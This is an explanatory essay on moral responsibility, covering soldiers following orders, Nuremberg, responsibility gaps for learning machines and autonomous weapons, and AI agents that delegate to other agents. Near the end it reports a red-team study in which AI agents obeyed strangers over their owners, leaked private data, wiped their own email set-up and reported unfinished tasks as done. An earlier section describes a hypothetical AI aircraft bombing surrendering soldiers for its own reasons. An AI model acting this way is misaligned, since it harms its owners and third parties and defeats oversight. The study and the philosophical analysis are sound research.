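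McMahan had anticipated an argument like Estlund's in earlier work, and replied that some acts are so objectionable that even a just and important institution cannot make them permissible. Executing a person one knows to be innocent, he said, is certainly one of them. Estlund answers that McMahan must then either say that Jason should free his prisoner too, or explain why death is different from 20 years in jail.

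Renzo raises what seems a more serious problem for the comparison with Jason. The convict lives under the court that convicted him, so one can argue that he, like Jason, has a duty to accept its honest mistakes. The citizens of a country under attack have no such duty to the attacking government. A fair procedure in one country might explain why its own citizens should accept its errors, but not why foreigners should be killed because of them.

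McMahan (2007) holds that most soldiers in an unjust war act impermissibly but have excuses, which reduce their culpability and sometimes remove it altogether. He can therefore deny that all of them deserve a murderer's blame without claiming that their responsibility moves to those who gave the orders.

Excuses don't cover every case. In his 2025 article, Estlund imagines an unjust invasion so incompetent that it would soon collapse on its own. The defending government reasonably believes that it must use force to save the country, and orders a soldier to kill the invaders. The soldier knows that killing them is unnecessary, so he can't plead ignorance. Estlund points out that being commanded is not itself an excuse, because a command doesn't make disobedience dangerous or burdensome. Unless the command makes the killing permissible, then, the soldier is a murderer. Estlund finds this verdict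 harsh but admits that others will accept it, and thinks that both sides have only intuition to rely on.

McMahan also holds that a soldier who is unsure about a war should presume that it is morally safer not to fight. Renzo replies that refusing can also be disastrous, since some wars are necessary to prevent a catastrophe. He proposes that a soldier should obey a legitimate state acting in good faith unless the soldier has good reason to believe the state is mistaken and is sufficiently confident of this. The soldier may weigh the lives he would take against his duty to obey only if he meets both conditions. Kutz doubts that this would restrain many soldiers in practice, because a government has an answer to every criticism of its war.

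### Moral choice at Nuremberg

After the Second World War, Nazi officials on trial at Nuremberg said they had only followed orders. In 1950 the United Nations' International Law Commission set out the legal principles behind the tribunal's work. Under Principle IV, acting on the order of a government or a superior does not relieve a person of responsibility under international law, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

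The condition makes the absence of a choice matter, not the presence of an order. A man whom bandits forced to kill at gunpoint might have had no more choice than a conscript whose officer threatened to shoot him. Principle IV therefore leaves room for an excuse based on coercion but none for Bates's idea that obedience itself wipes out the crime. It also gives no support to transfer, since Principle III denies heads of state and government officials any exemption because of their position. (A commander's own liability for crimes by subordinates is a further matter.)

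How much the condition excuses depends on what "possible" means. A soldier who obeys to avoid being shot has, in one sense, chosen to obey. Kaiserman considers someone who kills because another person threatens him. The killer may have weighed the threat and decided to give in, panicked and acted without responding to reasons at all, or done something in between. On Kaiserman's account, he is much more responsible for the death if he weighed the threat than if he panicked, although it can be hard to tell which he did. But even if he decided calmly, it may be unfair to blame him. It seems more sensible to ask whether he had an alternative he could reasonably be expected to take.

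Refusing is sometimes less dangerous than it looks. According to the Mises Review, McMahan cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only about 15 to 20 per cent of combatants in the Second World War fired their weapons. Some people dispute the figures, but many soldiers certainly did not fire, and most of them did not go to prison for it.

Principle IV also doesn't show that McMahan is right about soldiers who merely fight on the unjust side. As Kutz explains, the law of armed conflict holds national leaders responsible for starting an unjust war and soldiers responsible for how they fight. A soldier can't rely on a manifestly illegal order, such as an order to shell a building he knows is a working hospital. But if his superiors tell him that a former hospital now holds weapons, and he has no evidence against this, the law allows him to obey. Estlund's account gives the same result as Nuremberg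 in the most important case, because no Nazi official had good reason to think his government was honestly trying to act justly.

### Jose and Hana

Kutz tests these theories by imagining a soldier, Jose, who volunteered for the army of a reasonably just state. It sent him abroad to fight, and he followed the rules of war. Years later he learns that the war was unjust and that its leaders had relied on lies. He then meets Hana, a villager whose husband died because of what Jose did. Kutz asks whether Jose could tell her that he was justified at the time, that he bears no blame, and that she should take her complaint to his president.

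Kutz thinks he could not. Being a soldier was only part of who Jose was, and Hana still has something to forgive. Kutz concludes that soldiers like Jose may face a tragic choice between a duty to obey and a duty to resist, with neither overriding the other. Renzo disagrees that the choice is tragic. He argues that if a soldier refuses to fight because he is rightly confident that a war is unjust, his fellow citizens have no legitimate complaint against him, so his duty to obey must have been the weaker one. But Renzo agrees that Jose should regret what he did even if he was justified, and thinks Jose may owe Hana an apology or compensation.

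This is hard to reconcile with the view that authority moves responsibility to the top. If responsibility for the death had passed entirely to the president, Hana would have no more reason to want an explanation from Jose than from any other citizen of his country.

A defender could reply that people sometimes apologise for harm that was not their fault. Bernard Williams's example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels a regret that no bystander could share. But the driver never meant to hit anyone, whereas Jose went to war knowing that he would kill people, and decided to obey.

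## The view that no one is responsible when a machine acts beyond human control

Hana could ask Jose why he obeyed. If an autonomous drone had killed her husband, she could not have asked the drone, and perhaps no person had decided that he should die. Machines are therefore a hard case for both sides of the dispute. When Ana assigns Ben to the night shift, he can become responsible alongside her or, on the transfer view, instead of her. A machine that can't bear responsibility can't share it or take it over, so either people keep the responsibility for what the machine does or nobody has it.

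A responsibility gap arises when it seems someone should be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. The worry is about machines that work out for themselves how to do a task. A dispensing machine that jams raises little worry, because its makers decided in advance everything it was supposed to do.

### Matthias's learning machines

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual rules about responsibility for machines. An operating manual describes what a device does in normal use, which allows the operator to control it, and by using it as described she accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects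 a candle to explode.

No manual can describe in detail what a machine will do after it has learned from experience. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to steer. The rover then drives into a hole. No command from the operator on Earth caused this. The programmer can say that the method was sound, and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting.

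A better programmer could not have removed all such errors. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to try some things that turn out badly. Otherwise it could not adjust when, for example, a week-long conference on one floor ends. Engineers train neural networks by example instead of writing their rules, and Matthias points out that they can find out what a network has learned only by testing it. This is still largely true of the much bigger networks in today's AI systems.

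His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it and knows the relevant facts.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things a learning machine does, and nobody can predict them.
3. The machine is not responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for those things.

Matthias focuses mostly on the second premise and largely assumes the third. He thinks it would be unjust to blame people in these cases and unrealistic to give up the machines, so both moral practice and the law have to change.

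But the lift's manufacturer could have known that the lift would sometimes keep people waiting, even if it couldn't have known that this man would be stranded on this morning. Matthias replies that statistics are no guarantee against errors, even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance. Responsibility doesn't normally require a guarantee, though. Not knowing which night a tired nurse will misread a label doesn't excuse Ana for overworking him. In his footnotes, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, and that a society may decide to use a risky technology because of its benefits. In both cases people made a choice while they still had control, and critics of the responsibility gap have used such choices in their arguments.

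### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

The best-known version of this argument comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. His paper *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an aircraft, run by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The attack does not result from a targeting error or confused orders. The machine has a reason for it, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the pilot is a machine.

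Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to put the programmers on trial if they were not negligent. They may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns may make choices they could not predict or control. He compares them to the parents of grown-up children.

Sparrow argues that the more autonomous a machine is, the less fair it is to hold even the commanding officer responsible for what it does. When she orders long-range artillery to fire, she accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, he argues, her orders influence what it does without determining it.

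The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that nothing can be morally responsible unless people could punish it, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that others could pity or regret. He doubts that machines will ever meet this condition. If they did, their deaths would matter as much as soldiers' deaths, so sending them into battle in place of soldiers would not have the benefit armies hope for.

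Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death, partly because the families of the dead are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. An army could hold the officer responsible for everything the weapons do, but it might then punish her for something she couldn't control. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical because it would be unfair either to their victims or to the officer.

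Sparrow supports this with a comparison to child soldiers. Children can make decisions that their commanders don't control, but they don't understand those decisions well enough to deserve punishment, and he expects machines to remain in a similar position. The comparison can also count against him. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, points out that if a child soldier kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible. She armed the child knowing that this might happen and that she might be unable to stop it. Sparrow could answer that she is to blame for arming a child, which is not the same as ordering a massacre. An officer who ordered one would deserve more blame, but the deaths are still a foreseeable result of what she did, so she has outcome responsibility for them.

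Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for the machines in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This addresses only the first part of Gardner's distinction between bearing consequences and being able to explain oneself. A general who accepted such responsibility might have to apologise, resign or go to prison, which would give her a strong motive to keep unreliable weapons out of the field. But accepting it would not enable her to give the families the machine's reasons for bombing the column.

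### Control before the event

Many critics of the responsibility gap accept that nobody may have control at the moment a machine does harm, but they deny that responsibility requires it. The Cambridge chapter describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She could not steer during the seizure, but she knew one might happen, was able to weigh the risk, and chose to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the owner who travels in a self-driving car.

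*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm 2017) gives an even simpler example, a dangerous piece of equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. Its user can't predict or control it but is plainly responsible for the harm it does. Unpredictability alone therefore can't excuse the user of an autonomous weapon. Her only possible excuse is that the machine is an independent agent, and Nyholm doubts that most current systems are. A self-driving car pursues a destination chosen by somebody else, under rules that somebody else can change, so he describes it as working with people and under their authority. Sparrow's aircraft, by contrast, has reasons of its own, which might even include revenge for destroyed robots.

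*The Start Button Problem* argues that people exercise control over an autonomous system when they switch it on. In its main example, a fully automated car factory runs only when someone presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots make a substitute out of other parts instead of stopping, and produce a car that nobody designed. The paper grants that holding the person at the button entirely responsible may be too much. But it argues that someone who starts a system knowing that it will operate autonomously can foresee that it may make mistakes. A commander who activates a weapon can therefore be blamed when it kills the wrong person. The paper claims only to narrow the responsibility gap.

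Even this claim depends on who presses the button. If it is a junior employee who does so at six every morning and knows nothing about improvising robots, her action was necessary for the odd car to exist, but so was the electricity supply. The managers who bought robots that improvise, and the engineers who did not make them stop when a part was missing, had far more control over what happened.

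### Porter's self-driving car

Porter's doctoral thesis tries in detail to identify the right people to hold responsible. In her main example, Jacinta is riding in a self-driving car that takes a street beside a park to avoid a traffic jam. A small child runs out from behind parked cars, and the sensors detect the child late because the trees cast striped shadows across the road. The car signals to Jacinta to take over, but she doesn't have enough time, and the car hits and injures the child. Porter asks what follows if nobody was negligent.

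Porter accepts much of what Matthias and Sparrow say, including that in some cases nobody foresaw the harm and nobody can intervene effectively. But she denies that nobody is then responsible. Under the existing idea of tracing, a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink and drive. Porter extends tracing to cover earlier choices that work through somebody or something else. She calls the delegator a principal and the delegate a proxy. According to her "principal-proxy tracing principle", the consequences of the proxy's actions are as morally attributable to the principal as if the principal had acted personally.

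Porter bases this principle on three features of delegation. The principal sets the task going, the proxy takes a person's place in doing it, and the principal authorises the proxy to act for her. Setting something going is not enough to make someone responsible for the harm that follows. For example, someone who organises a cricket match isn't responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. Porter thinks the other two features explain why a harm done by a proxy counts as done in the principal's name.

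A self-driving car has two classes of principal. Jacinta is what Porter calls a low-level principal, the person who hands over the driving on the day. The high-level principals are the engineers who built limits into the car and the regulators who approved it for the road. Myrtle drives in Jacinta's place, but how it drives reflects the engineers' decisions, within bounds the regulators set.

This could make a huge number of people responsible, so Porter restricts it to those who made the final decision at each stage: that the car was ready, that it could go on the roads, and that it would make this journey. A computer scientist whose discovery was used in the software is not a principal. Porter also suggests that principals could have a duty to name themselves in advance and document their decisions, except for ordinary users like Jacinta. This would help with the problem of many hands.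 But a junior engineer who hid a known fault from the person signing off the car would presumably be responsible too, on ordinary grounds.

### Having to answer and deserving blame

Porter separates attributability from blameworthiness. If the child's injury is attributable to Jacinta, she is open to moral appraisal and has to justify her decision to use the car. This is close to what answerability means here. Whether she deserves blame depends on how good her justification is.

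A principal must pass three tests to escape blame. She must not have been negligent. The risk assessment must have considered moral values, such as whether the people exposed to the danger also benefit from it and can avoid it. And the purpose of using the machine must have justified the risk. Jacinta can mostly leave the second test to the regulators, but the third applies to her. She fails it if she took the car out to enjoy a new toy, and she may pass if she chose it because it was safer or polluted less. Regulators would also be blameworthy for the injury if they approved self-driving cars to show off their country's technology, but might not be if they did so to reduce deaths on the road. If everyone passes all three tests, nobody deserves blame, but they all still have to answer for their decisions.

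The separation is useful because many arguments for a responsibility gap show at most that nobody deserves blame. The third test, however, seems too strict. Suppose that Myrtle drives twice as safely as Jacinta would. If Jacinta lets it drive her to the supermarket for fun, she halves the danger to every child on the route. If she had driven herself, carefully, and hit a child whom no driver could have avoided, few people would blame her for driving on a trivial errand. Porter argues that harm from a machine is special because it can be surprising and nobody may be able to stop it. The child's mother may well feel this way, but it's hard to believe that this difference outweighs halving the risk.

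### When the harm could not have been foreseen

Most of the harms in this debate are unforeseen only in their details. Nobody foresaw that Myrtle would fail to detect that child in that light, but hitting a child is one of the first dangers anyone would think of when putting a car on the road. In another of Porter's examples, a robot helps care home residents stand up. One man's unusual way of expressing his preferences, combined with the noise of a lawnmower outside, leads the robot to wrench his shoulders and wrists. The cause is bizarre, but too much force is an obvious worry with a lifting robot. Ordinary tracing works in these cases because the harm is of the kind that made the task risky. The Cambridge chapter makes the same point about cars and weapons, and adds that users ought to know about such dangers even if they don't.

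Responsibility is harder to assign when no one suspected that kind of harm was possible. Suppose the robot's motor hums at a pitch that causes seizures in people with a condition that doctors have not yet discovered, and one resident has a seizure and dies. Ordinary tracing leads back to the decisions of the manager who bought the robot and of its makers, but they were not at fault and could not have foreseen this kind of risk. The chapter concedes that there may be a gap in responsibility when the consequences are unforeseeable. Porter does not concede this, because her principle covers everything a proxy does, foreseen or not.

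Her principle supports less here than it seems to. Like Hobbes's claim about actors and authors, it works much better for contracts than for wrongdoing. Someone who acts "personally" can also have an excuse. If the manager had switched on an electric fan with the same hum, she would have caused the seizure herself but had a perfect excuse. Treating what the robot did as her own act gives her the same excuse. She is still answerable to the family for why she bought the robot and what she checked, but the principle gives no reason to think her more responsible for the death than if she had used the fan.

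The fan example also shows that such deaths are not a problem specific to machines that learn. Matthias himself says that if an ordinary remote-controlled rover is lost in a Martian sandstorm through nobody's fault, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. Learning machines may just produce more surprises, and developers who know this can take it into account. Someone who releases a system knowing that it may do harm in ways she can't describe is gambling with other people's safety. It seems fair to hold her responsible for at least the harms that more testing or a more limited release would probably have prevented.

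### Five possible gaps

Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together. Later writers have divided the problem up. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, distinguishes five kinds of gap, which the law professor Rebecca Crootof lists in her review of the paper for the online journal Jotwell. Applied to Jacinta's accident, they look like this:

| Kind of gap | Who would be missing | After Jacinta's accident |
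|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Someone to explain the harm publicly | No gap, if the principals can explain their decisions |
| Culpability | Someone to blame | A gap in blame, if everyone acted well |
| Compensation | Someone to pay | An insurer can pay |
| Obligation | Someone who ensures that the harm is avoided | No gap, if engineers and regulators have that duty and carry it out |
| Virtue | Someone who takes responsibility | Depends on how the people involved respond |

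The table makes the gap look less mysterious. Nyholm describes a proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin to make all users of automated cars pay a tax or compulsory insurance, because they all create the same risk and only bad luck distinguishes those whose cars hurt someone. This would deal with compensation but would not satisfy people who want someone punished, a problem that Danaher had earlier called the "retribution gap". But the wish to punish someone doesn't show that anyone deserves punishment. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that a key question in this debate is the old one of how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment.

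The Cambridge chapter goes further and argues that even a real responsibility gap need not be a moral problem. If blame is meant to prevent the harm from happening again, a programmer may be able to fix the system without anyone being punished. If it is meant to affirm the victim's worth, a funeral can do that too. Both points are fair, but a funeral doesn't tell the family why the person died, and on Sparrow's account that explanation is one of the things they are owed.

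### Letting a machine make the tragic choice

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps may even be welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, which have strong moral reasons on both sides, such as when a doctor must decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator. According to Crootof's review, Danaher describes three ways of coping. People can persuade themselves that the choice is easy, hand it to somebody else, or make it and live with the psychological burden. Taking responsibility has moral value, but it can turn the person who decides into a scapegoat. Handing the choice to another person only passes the burden to them. A machine would not suffer from it, so Danaher argues that people should sometimes delegate such choices to machines and accept the gap that results.

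One example is online content moderation, in which people look at disturbing material all day so that others don't have to. Software that did the job equally well would spare them a great deal of distress. This is a good reason to use the software, but it doesn't depend on a responsibility gap, because the company could stop employing people to look at the material and remain fully responsible for what it removes.

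The ventilator case is a better test. An obvious reply is that someone must answer for the choice to use a machine. Before a hospital installs a program to allocate ventilators, its managers have to approve what the program will favour, such as the chance of survival, the years of life to be gained or the order of arrival. These are the same considerations that made the doctor's choice tragic. Porter had already discussed "agency laundering", Rubel, Castro and Pham's term for obscuring one's moral responsibility by enlisting a technology to act. Managers who tell a dead patient's family only that the computer decided are obscuring their responsibility in this way.

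Danaher still has a point. If the hospital tosses a coin, the doctors have to answer for using it, but nobody chooses which patient lives, and no doctor has to remember making that choice about two people she had met. A program that applies a rule the managers settled months earlier can similarly lighten the burden of choosing between particular people, but it doesn't lighten the responsibility for choosing the rule or for having too few ventilators.

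### Blaming the nearest human

Machines can also lead people to blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in complex automated systems and the media coverage of them. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who is blamed for an accident despite having had limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. The moral version protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator, according to a notice of a talk by Elish from EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

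Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column about the idea, mentions the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France aircraft and the safety driver in an Uber test car. At Three Mile Island, where part of the reactor core melted in 1979, a valve had stuck open, but the control panel light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The panel contributed to the operators' serious mistakes.

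Companies have an interest in who gets blamed. Nyholm compares two crashes in 2016. In February a Google test car hit a bus in California, injuring nobody, and Google said it bore "some responsibility". In May a Tesla on autopilot collided with a truck that its sensors had not spotted, and the man in the car died. Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible", but it also promised to make its sensors better at spotting moving objects in strong sunlight.

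A careless version of the retention view would encourage this, because people who assume that some human being is always responsible may stop looking once they find one. Elish's definition allows that the operator may have had some control and so be partly at fault, as a safety driver is if she watches television instead of the road. But her fault doesn't explain why a company relied on one person to stay alert for hours when she hardly ever had to intervene.

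*Meaningful human control* describes a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself. The manufacturer advertises this, but the driver has to stay alert throughout and take over when an alarm sounds. Telling her to stay alert gives her a duty but not the ability to carry it out. The paper requires at least one person who designs or uses such a system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of it. That person may be an engineer rather than the driver.

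Porter's account can avoid creating crumple zones if we trace responsibility to the right decision. Jacinta has to answer for choosing to travel in Myrtle, but not for failing to take the wheel in the few seconds she had, because nobody could have done it. Crootof recalls an argument that fully autonomous cars should not have steering wheels, because after a fatal crash the occupant would unfairly blame herself for not having used one.

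### Could the machine answer for itself?

All these arguments depend on the assumption that today's machines are not morally responsible, which seems right but may not always be. The Cambridge chapter describes a case in which scientists replace a person's nerve cells one at a time with microchips that do the same job, and uses it to question whether it is absurd to think that something made of chips could feel pain. Feeling pain would not be enough to make a machine responsible, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds them morally responsible for knocking over a vase. Porter thinks that future machines might bear a little responsibility, alongside their principals, if they came to act out of real concern for others, as Ben bears responsibility alongside Ana.

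In 2019 the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This argument is incomplete, because Sparrow agrees that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine but worries that it may lapse instead. The principle makes better sense as an instruction to governments not to use a weapon unless some person can properly answer for it. Another principle calls for such weapons to operate within a responsible chain of human command and control.

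*The Start Button Problem* mentions a proposal to settle legal responsibility outside war by making AI systems legal persons. This might instead obscure human responsibility, depending on the details. Companies are legal persons, and a court can order a company to pay damages and still punish a director for her own crimes. If the law let the injured child's family sue Myrtle as well as its manufacturer, the manufacturer would have no new excuse. But if they could sue only Myrtle, the people who built it, approved it and sent it out on the road could all blame the car.

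## Responsibility when AI agents delegate to other agents

AI agents, programs that plan and act towards a goal over many steps, can delegate parts of the jobs people give them. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to more users, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Dots can send email and make purchases through any accounts a user connects. Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, can also use her logins and look at her calendar, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026). *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes such an agent as the user's representative, which has no rights of its own in her accounts and whose access she must be able to withdraw.

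Suppose in January Ana asks her AI assistant to book a flight to a conference in Lisbon, leaving on 3 June. The assistant doesn't sell tickets, so it hires another company's booking agent and gives it the date as 03/06. The booking agent reads this as 6 March and spends $900 of Ana's money on a non-refundable ticket. No person looks at the date between Ana's request and the receipt.

If neither agent can deserve blame or pay with its own money, only Ana and the two companies are left to hold responsible. The mistake can be traced to ordinary human choices. Somebody let the assistant send dates in a format that people in different countries read differently, and somebody let the booking agent buy tickets without checking. But the two companies may never have dealt with each other before that afternoon, and each can blame the other's agent.

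### What moves in Google DeepMind's design

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, proposes rules for chains like this one. The details are closer to the retention view, although the paper's definition of delegation sounds like the transfer view because it includes a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability.

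Authority here means permissions. Ana's assistant may have access to her inbox, calendar and bank card, but it can pass on only what the subtask needs. The booking agent might get her name, her passport number and a mandate, which is a cryptographically signed permission to spend up to a set amount. The assistant keeps the permissions it grants, and Ana can still withdraw them. Because she can intervene, this is not a complete transfer like the one an air traffic controller makes at the end of a shift.

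Responsibility is a task that the receiving agent has agreed to do. The agent bids for the task, and a contract sets out its role, its limits and how someone will check the result. The agent can decline, which partly answers the complaint in *The Start Button Problem* that an AI system cannot refuse a task. But an agent's bid can cost money only if a person or company backs it.

Accountability covers who must make up for a failure. Agents "cannot absolve themselves of accountability by blaming subcontractors". If agent A hires agent B and B hires agent C, A has no contract with C, so B has to check C's work and send A signed evidence that it did. If C fails, A claims from B, and B claims from C.

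| What "moves" | What the receiving agent gets | What the agent that hired it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Permission to do the subtask and no more | Its own, wider permissions |
| Responsibility | A defined task that it has accepted | The whole of the task that it accepted itself |
| Accountability | A duty to make good its failures to the agent that hired it | The same duty to whoever hired that agent |

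Everything in the last column still applies after the assistant hires the booking agent. The whole table is consistent with Rickover's view. Like the army's rules, though, it covers only what the parties have agreed to owe one another.

The receiving agent deposits money as a bond, which it can lose if its work is bad, but the design treats the work as good unless someone challenges it within a fixed period. Ana might not look at the ticket until May. If she finds an error then, it would still lower the booking agent's reputation score, but she might be too late to claim from the bond.

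### Liability firebreaks

Delegation chains can be much longer than Ana's, and users can't be expected to audit an agent hired several steps down the chain. To keep accountability from being lost, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks". At an agreed point in the chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask a human for new authority. They want stricter firebreaks for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database. Buying a non-refundable ticket is a small example of an irreversible action.

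Under the first option, Ana gets her $900 back from the company that runs her assistant, without having to find out which agent misread the date. This moves a liability, which Gardner thinks people can do by agreement, but it doesn't change who chose the date format. Under the second option, the assistant shows Ana "6 March, non-refundable" and waits. If she approves, she has directed the purchase herself and is responsible for the outcome.

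That holds if the question gave her a real chance to notice. After twenty such questions in a day, she may approve the next one without reading it. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger and warn against putting people into a chain merely to absorb liability, which would make them what Elish calls moral crumple zones. They propose letting routine steps through and interrupting only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. An agent should also query an instruction that looks harmless but is ambiguous, such as "03/06", because small misunderstandings spread quickly when each agent passes on what it receives.

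Delegation therefore passes an assigned duty along the chain, with a budget and a record attached. The record, which nobody can alter later, shows who delegated what to whom. It helps establish who must explain the mistake and who must pay for it, but not who deserves blame. Tomašev and colleagues also think today's agents severely lack the capacity for moral decisions, so it would be odd to read their paper as saying that moral responsibility passes to the booking agent.

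### Burgess and the receiver's choice

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) reaches a different result by starting from the agent that receives a request or an offer. It uses promise theory, a way of describing systems made of independent parts. The theory defines an "agent" as any independent actor, including a person, and a "promise" as any signal of what an agent intends or is fit to do. Even the shape of a door handle counts as a promise to open the door. The theory's basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour.

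Burgess means this as a fact about control. The assistant can ask for a ticket, but only the booking agent determines its own actions. From this he derives the Downstream Principle, that the receiver always has the last choice in a chain of offers. Someone who throws a ball can't make another person catch it. The receiver is therefore responsible for accepting an offer, refusing it or finding a second supplier. Burgess also applies the principle within a single AI agent, where the language model's output is only a suggestion and the program built around the model is responsible for acting on it, however inappropriate the suggestion was.

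In Ana's case, everyone is downstream of someone else. Ana accepted the assistant's services, the booking agent accepted an ambiguous date when the assistant passed on her request, and the assistant accepted the wrong ticket from the booking agent. Under the principle, each of them is responsible for a choice, so it does not single out one of them. But the choices did not matter equally, because the booking agent could have asked which date was meant before it paid, whereas the money was already spent when the ticket reached the assistant.

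Burgess disagrees with the DeepMind design about complaints. Tomašev and colleagues would have Ana complain to the assistant's side of the chain, which could not avoid responsibility by blaming its subcontractor. Burgess thinks that pushing responsibility back towards a supplier will inevitably end in frustration, and he gives the end user "the final responsibility" for using the chain at all. The two accounts are more compatible when there is a guarantee. The assistant's company can't promise that another company's agent will read a date correctly, but it can promise to pay if the agent misreads it, because that is a promise about its own money. A firebreak can work this way. The main disagreement is over who bears the loss when nobody has promised to.

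Burgess seems too hard on receivers, who can refuse only what they can recognise as bad. He writes that if a tool lies about its results, the agent using it is responsible for rejecting them. But when the general lied to the gunner about the farmhouse, the lie excused the gunner, not the general. Burgess's own rule that autonomous agents are responsible for their choices should make a liar at least as responsible as the person who believed him.

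### The owner's "ultimate responsibility"

Burgess also says that an AI agent's owner "has the ultimate responsibility for its agents". If responsibility for a decision always comes from within whatever made it, it is hard to see how the owner could be responsible for the agent's decision.

One answer is that the owner is responsible for her own choices, such as which safeguards to build in and what the agent may do. Burgess supports this reading when he says that negligent policies for operating an agent could shift the balance of blame. This answer is a form of tracing, and it doesn't require anyone to promise on anyone else's behalf. But it gives the owner less than ultimate responsibility for her agents, because they may do things that were not a foreseeable result of any choice she made. Another answer is that society makes owners liable. Burgess regards authority as a convention, so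 he could accept this, but then the owner's responsibility comes from the convention and not from promise theory.

"Ultimate" can't mean that the search ends with the owner, because Burgess uses the same word for the AI agent's responsibility to protect its user, and he concludes that a chain of responsibility may have no unique end. He suggests extending responsibility to AI agents where tracing the chain becomes impractical, treating them first as artefacts, then as minors, and eventually as responsible individuals. Impracticality is a weak reason for this, since a machine doesn't become able to answer for a mistake just because investigators can't work out which engineer made it. California already bars defendants from pleading that their AI system acted autonomously.

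It is also unclear who "the owner" is when Ana subscribes to an assistant that a company built and runs. She connects the accounts, and the company controls nearly everything else. Contracts often resolve this against the user. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of service it examined treat whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent did by itself. Under such terms, Ana counts as having bought the ticket for 6 March. Burgess agrees that accepting terms and conditions transfers responsibility for safe use to the user, but admits that people often accept them "with only half a thought". A contract may settle who pays, within whatever limits the law sets, but it can't make Ana the one who misread the date. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* suggests recording separately who started an action, who approved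 the plan and who carried it out, and in Ana's case the record would show no approval.

### Who could answer in a test deployment

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own isolated computers. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The study describes eleven cases in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information or damaged the systems they were running on. It was designed to show that such failures happen, not to measure how often they do.

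In one case, someone other than an agent's owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it wiped its own email set-up. The person had confirmed this step twice, but the owner did not know about it. The message survived on the email provider's server. Shapira and colleagues list five candidates for fault: the person who asked, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers whose software gave the agent unrestricted access to the machine, and the company that trained the model. They leave the question open and use "responsibility" only for the accountability of people and institutions.

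*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) presents the study as demonstrating that no party is clearly responsible. That goes too far, because the fact that several parties may be responsible doesn't excuse any of them. If this had happened outside a test, the person who twice confirmed a drastic step would have known roughly what would happen, and the people who gave the agent such wide powers could have foreseen that it might misuse them. They could all be responsible for the damage. It is harder to say how much blame each deserves, as it is in many accidents that don't involve AI.

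The findings raise more problems for the two accounts of agent chains. The agents had no reliable way to tell their owner from a stranger and tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent or had spoken last. If an agent will accept almost anything from anyone, its acceptance is weak evidence of who ought to bear a loss. Agents also sometimes reported unfinished tasks as done, so a signed report from such an agent proves only that the agent sent it. Adding a second agent does not always help. In another case, two agents rightly dismissed a suspicious message, but both had relied on the same account to confirm who they were dealing with, and according to the message that account had been stolen.

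In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis (2026) recalls that Nick Leeson, whose losses brought down Barings Bank in 1995, effectively controlled both the trading and the office that processed the trades. The inquiry faulted the managers for failing to separate these duties. For Ana, a useful check would likewise not rely on either agent's report, but would compare the airline's own confirmation with the wording of her original request.

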